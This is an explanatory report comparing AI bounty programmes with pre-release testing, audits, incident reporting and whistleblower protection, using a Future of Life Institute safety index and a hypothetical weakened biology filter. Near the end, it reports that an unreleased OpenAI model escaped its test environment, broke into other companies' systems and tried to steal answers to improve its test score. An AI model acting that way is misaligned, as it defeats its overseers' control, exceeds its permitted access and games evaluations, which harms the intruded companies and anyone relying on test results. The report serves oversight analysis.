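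The evidence behind the grades is more useful than the grades. For each company, the institute lists who may take part, what the programme covers, what it pays and what participants must keep secret, so an investor can compare the programmes in a few minutes. But the entries mostly describe rules and contain hardly any results, such as how many serious flaws each company fixed. They are therefore better evidence of how a programme is meant to work than of whether it works.

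The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and cannot verify companies' claims. It also finds it hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that keeps good practices secret. It sent a survey to all nine companies, and five replied, but the survey has no section specifically about bounties. Its sections cover whistleblowing, testing before release, internal use of models and general safety practices.

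The report is inconsistent on at least one point. In the summary, the institute praises Meta because its "bug bounties cover catastrophic risk factors", but in the detailed evidence it describes Meta's AI bounty as restricted to privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data. Readers should check Meta's own rules before relying on the praise.

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, six days before Anthropic released Fable 5, so its grades do not cover the open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks that followed. Comparing editions is still useful. In July 2025, the institute listed OpenAI as offering safety researchers early access to models but no announced payments. A year later, it listed a $25,000 biology bounty. It listed no programme for DeepSeek or Z.ai (called Zhipu AI in 2025) in either edition.

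### How programmes compare with other oversight

A bounty is one of several ways to learn about flaws, and the others give outsiders different information and powers.

| Arrangement | What it can see | Who controls the information | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure or bounty programme | Released products, and anything else the developer opens to participants | The developer, unless the finder is free to publish | Nothing |
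| Testing before release | An unreleased model, for as long as the agreement allows | Mostly the developer | Nothing, unless a law or contract makes release depend on the results |
| Independent audit | Records, staff and decisions within the audit's terms | The auditor and the developer, under their contract or the law | Access to records, if a law or contract grants it |
| Compulsory incident reporting | Events that meet the legal definition | The developer until it reports, then the regulator | A report, with penalties for failing to send one |
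| Whistleblower protection | Whatever an employee knows | The employee, until they tell someone | No disclosure, but the employer must not retaliate |

Testing before release gives outsiders better access than most bounties do, though often only briefly. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access it had given an outside evaluator before a release was between two and three weeks. Some evaluators had used versions without the usual safeguards, which helps them measure what a model can do if somebody gets past them. Evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish pre-release results, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have the final say on what appears in the documents they publish with their models.

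New laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers releasing a new frontier model to summarise how much outside evaluators were involved. A regulator or journalist can use these summaries to see who tested a model, but the summaries need not include everything the evaluators found.

An auditor can examine the company's actions as well as its model's behaviour, but this kind of oversight is rare. The institute's experts concluded that almost no company obtains a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

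Compulsory reporting is the only arrangement in the table that requires a developer to disclose bad news without being asked. Under rules such as the AI Act's, the duty usually begins after something has gone wrong, and the developer must first recognise the event as an incident.

Employees often know about a problem before anyone else, but they may lose their jobs for revealing it. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy by June 2026. Even the better policies scored at or near zero on some of the later stages, such as quality checks on how the system works. A company's behaviour can also conflict with its policy. The experts marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone from criticising the company.

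### Which would catch this flaw?

Suppose a developer's model has a filter for dangerous biology questions. Two months after release, an engineer makes the filter less strict on weekday afternoons, when traffic is heaviest, to shorten waiting times. The engineer's manager learns that the filter now misses a third of known attacks during those hours, but decides to leave it that way until new computers arrive in the spring.

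Testing before release would miss this flaw because the engineer made the change afterwards. Incident reporting would probably miss it until somebody used the model to cause harm and the developer traced the harm to the filter.

A bounty participant working in the afternoon might find the flaw. The developer's staff might retest the attack the next morning, find that it doesn't work and reject the report. Even if they accepted the report, the participant would learn only that the filter sometimes fails, not that a manager already knew.

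An auditor who compared the filter's settings with the company's safety policy could find the change and the manager's decision. But if audits are yearly, the discovery could come many months later, and the auditor might have no right to see the settings.

The engineer has known about the flaw since the first day and could expose it sooner than anyone else if there were a safe way to tell a regulator. The bounty programme's records could then support the engineer's account, because a rejected report would show that the filter was failing when the report was submitted.

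The answer changes if the engineer made the filter less strict by accident. Nobody inside the company would know, so a whistleblower would have nothing to report, and the bounty might be the best chance of finding the flaw. A regulator that treats any of these arrangements as a substitute for the others therefore loses a way of finding problems.

### What outside testers cannot reach

Participants in an ordinary bounty cannot test a model that the developer uses only inside the company, which can be a serious gap. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of several companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Future of Life Institute (2026) recounted in its newsletter that the model was trying to steal answers to improve its score on a test. Members of the public could not have reported beforehand that the model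 was prone to such behaviour, because they had no access to it.

Developers can let outsiders test unreleased systems, as Anthropic did with its safeguards in 2025, but they choose the system, the testers and the date. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside tests of its model finished only after broad internal use. Meta's outside tests finished before broad internal use began. An investor or regulator can ask every developer when outside testing finished and when broad internal use began. If internal use came first, a flaw in the model could have caused harm inside the company before testing was complete.

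Outside testers also cannot see how a company decides what to do about a known risk. At OpenAI, for instance, leadership can override the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. A tester who finds a dangerous flaw in a released model cannot tell whether the group missed it or warned about it and was overruled. To find out, a regulator would need the group's written advice and the leadership's reply, or an employee willing to describe them.
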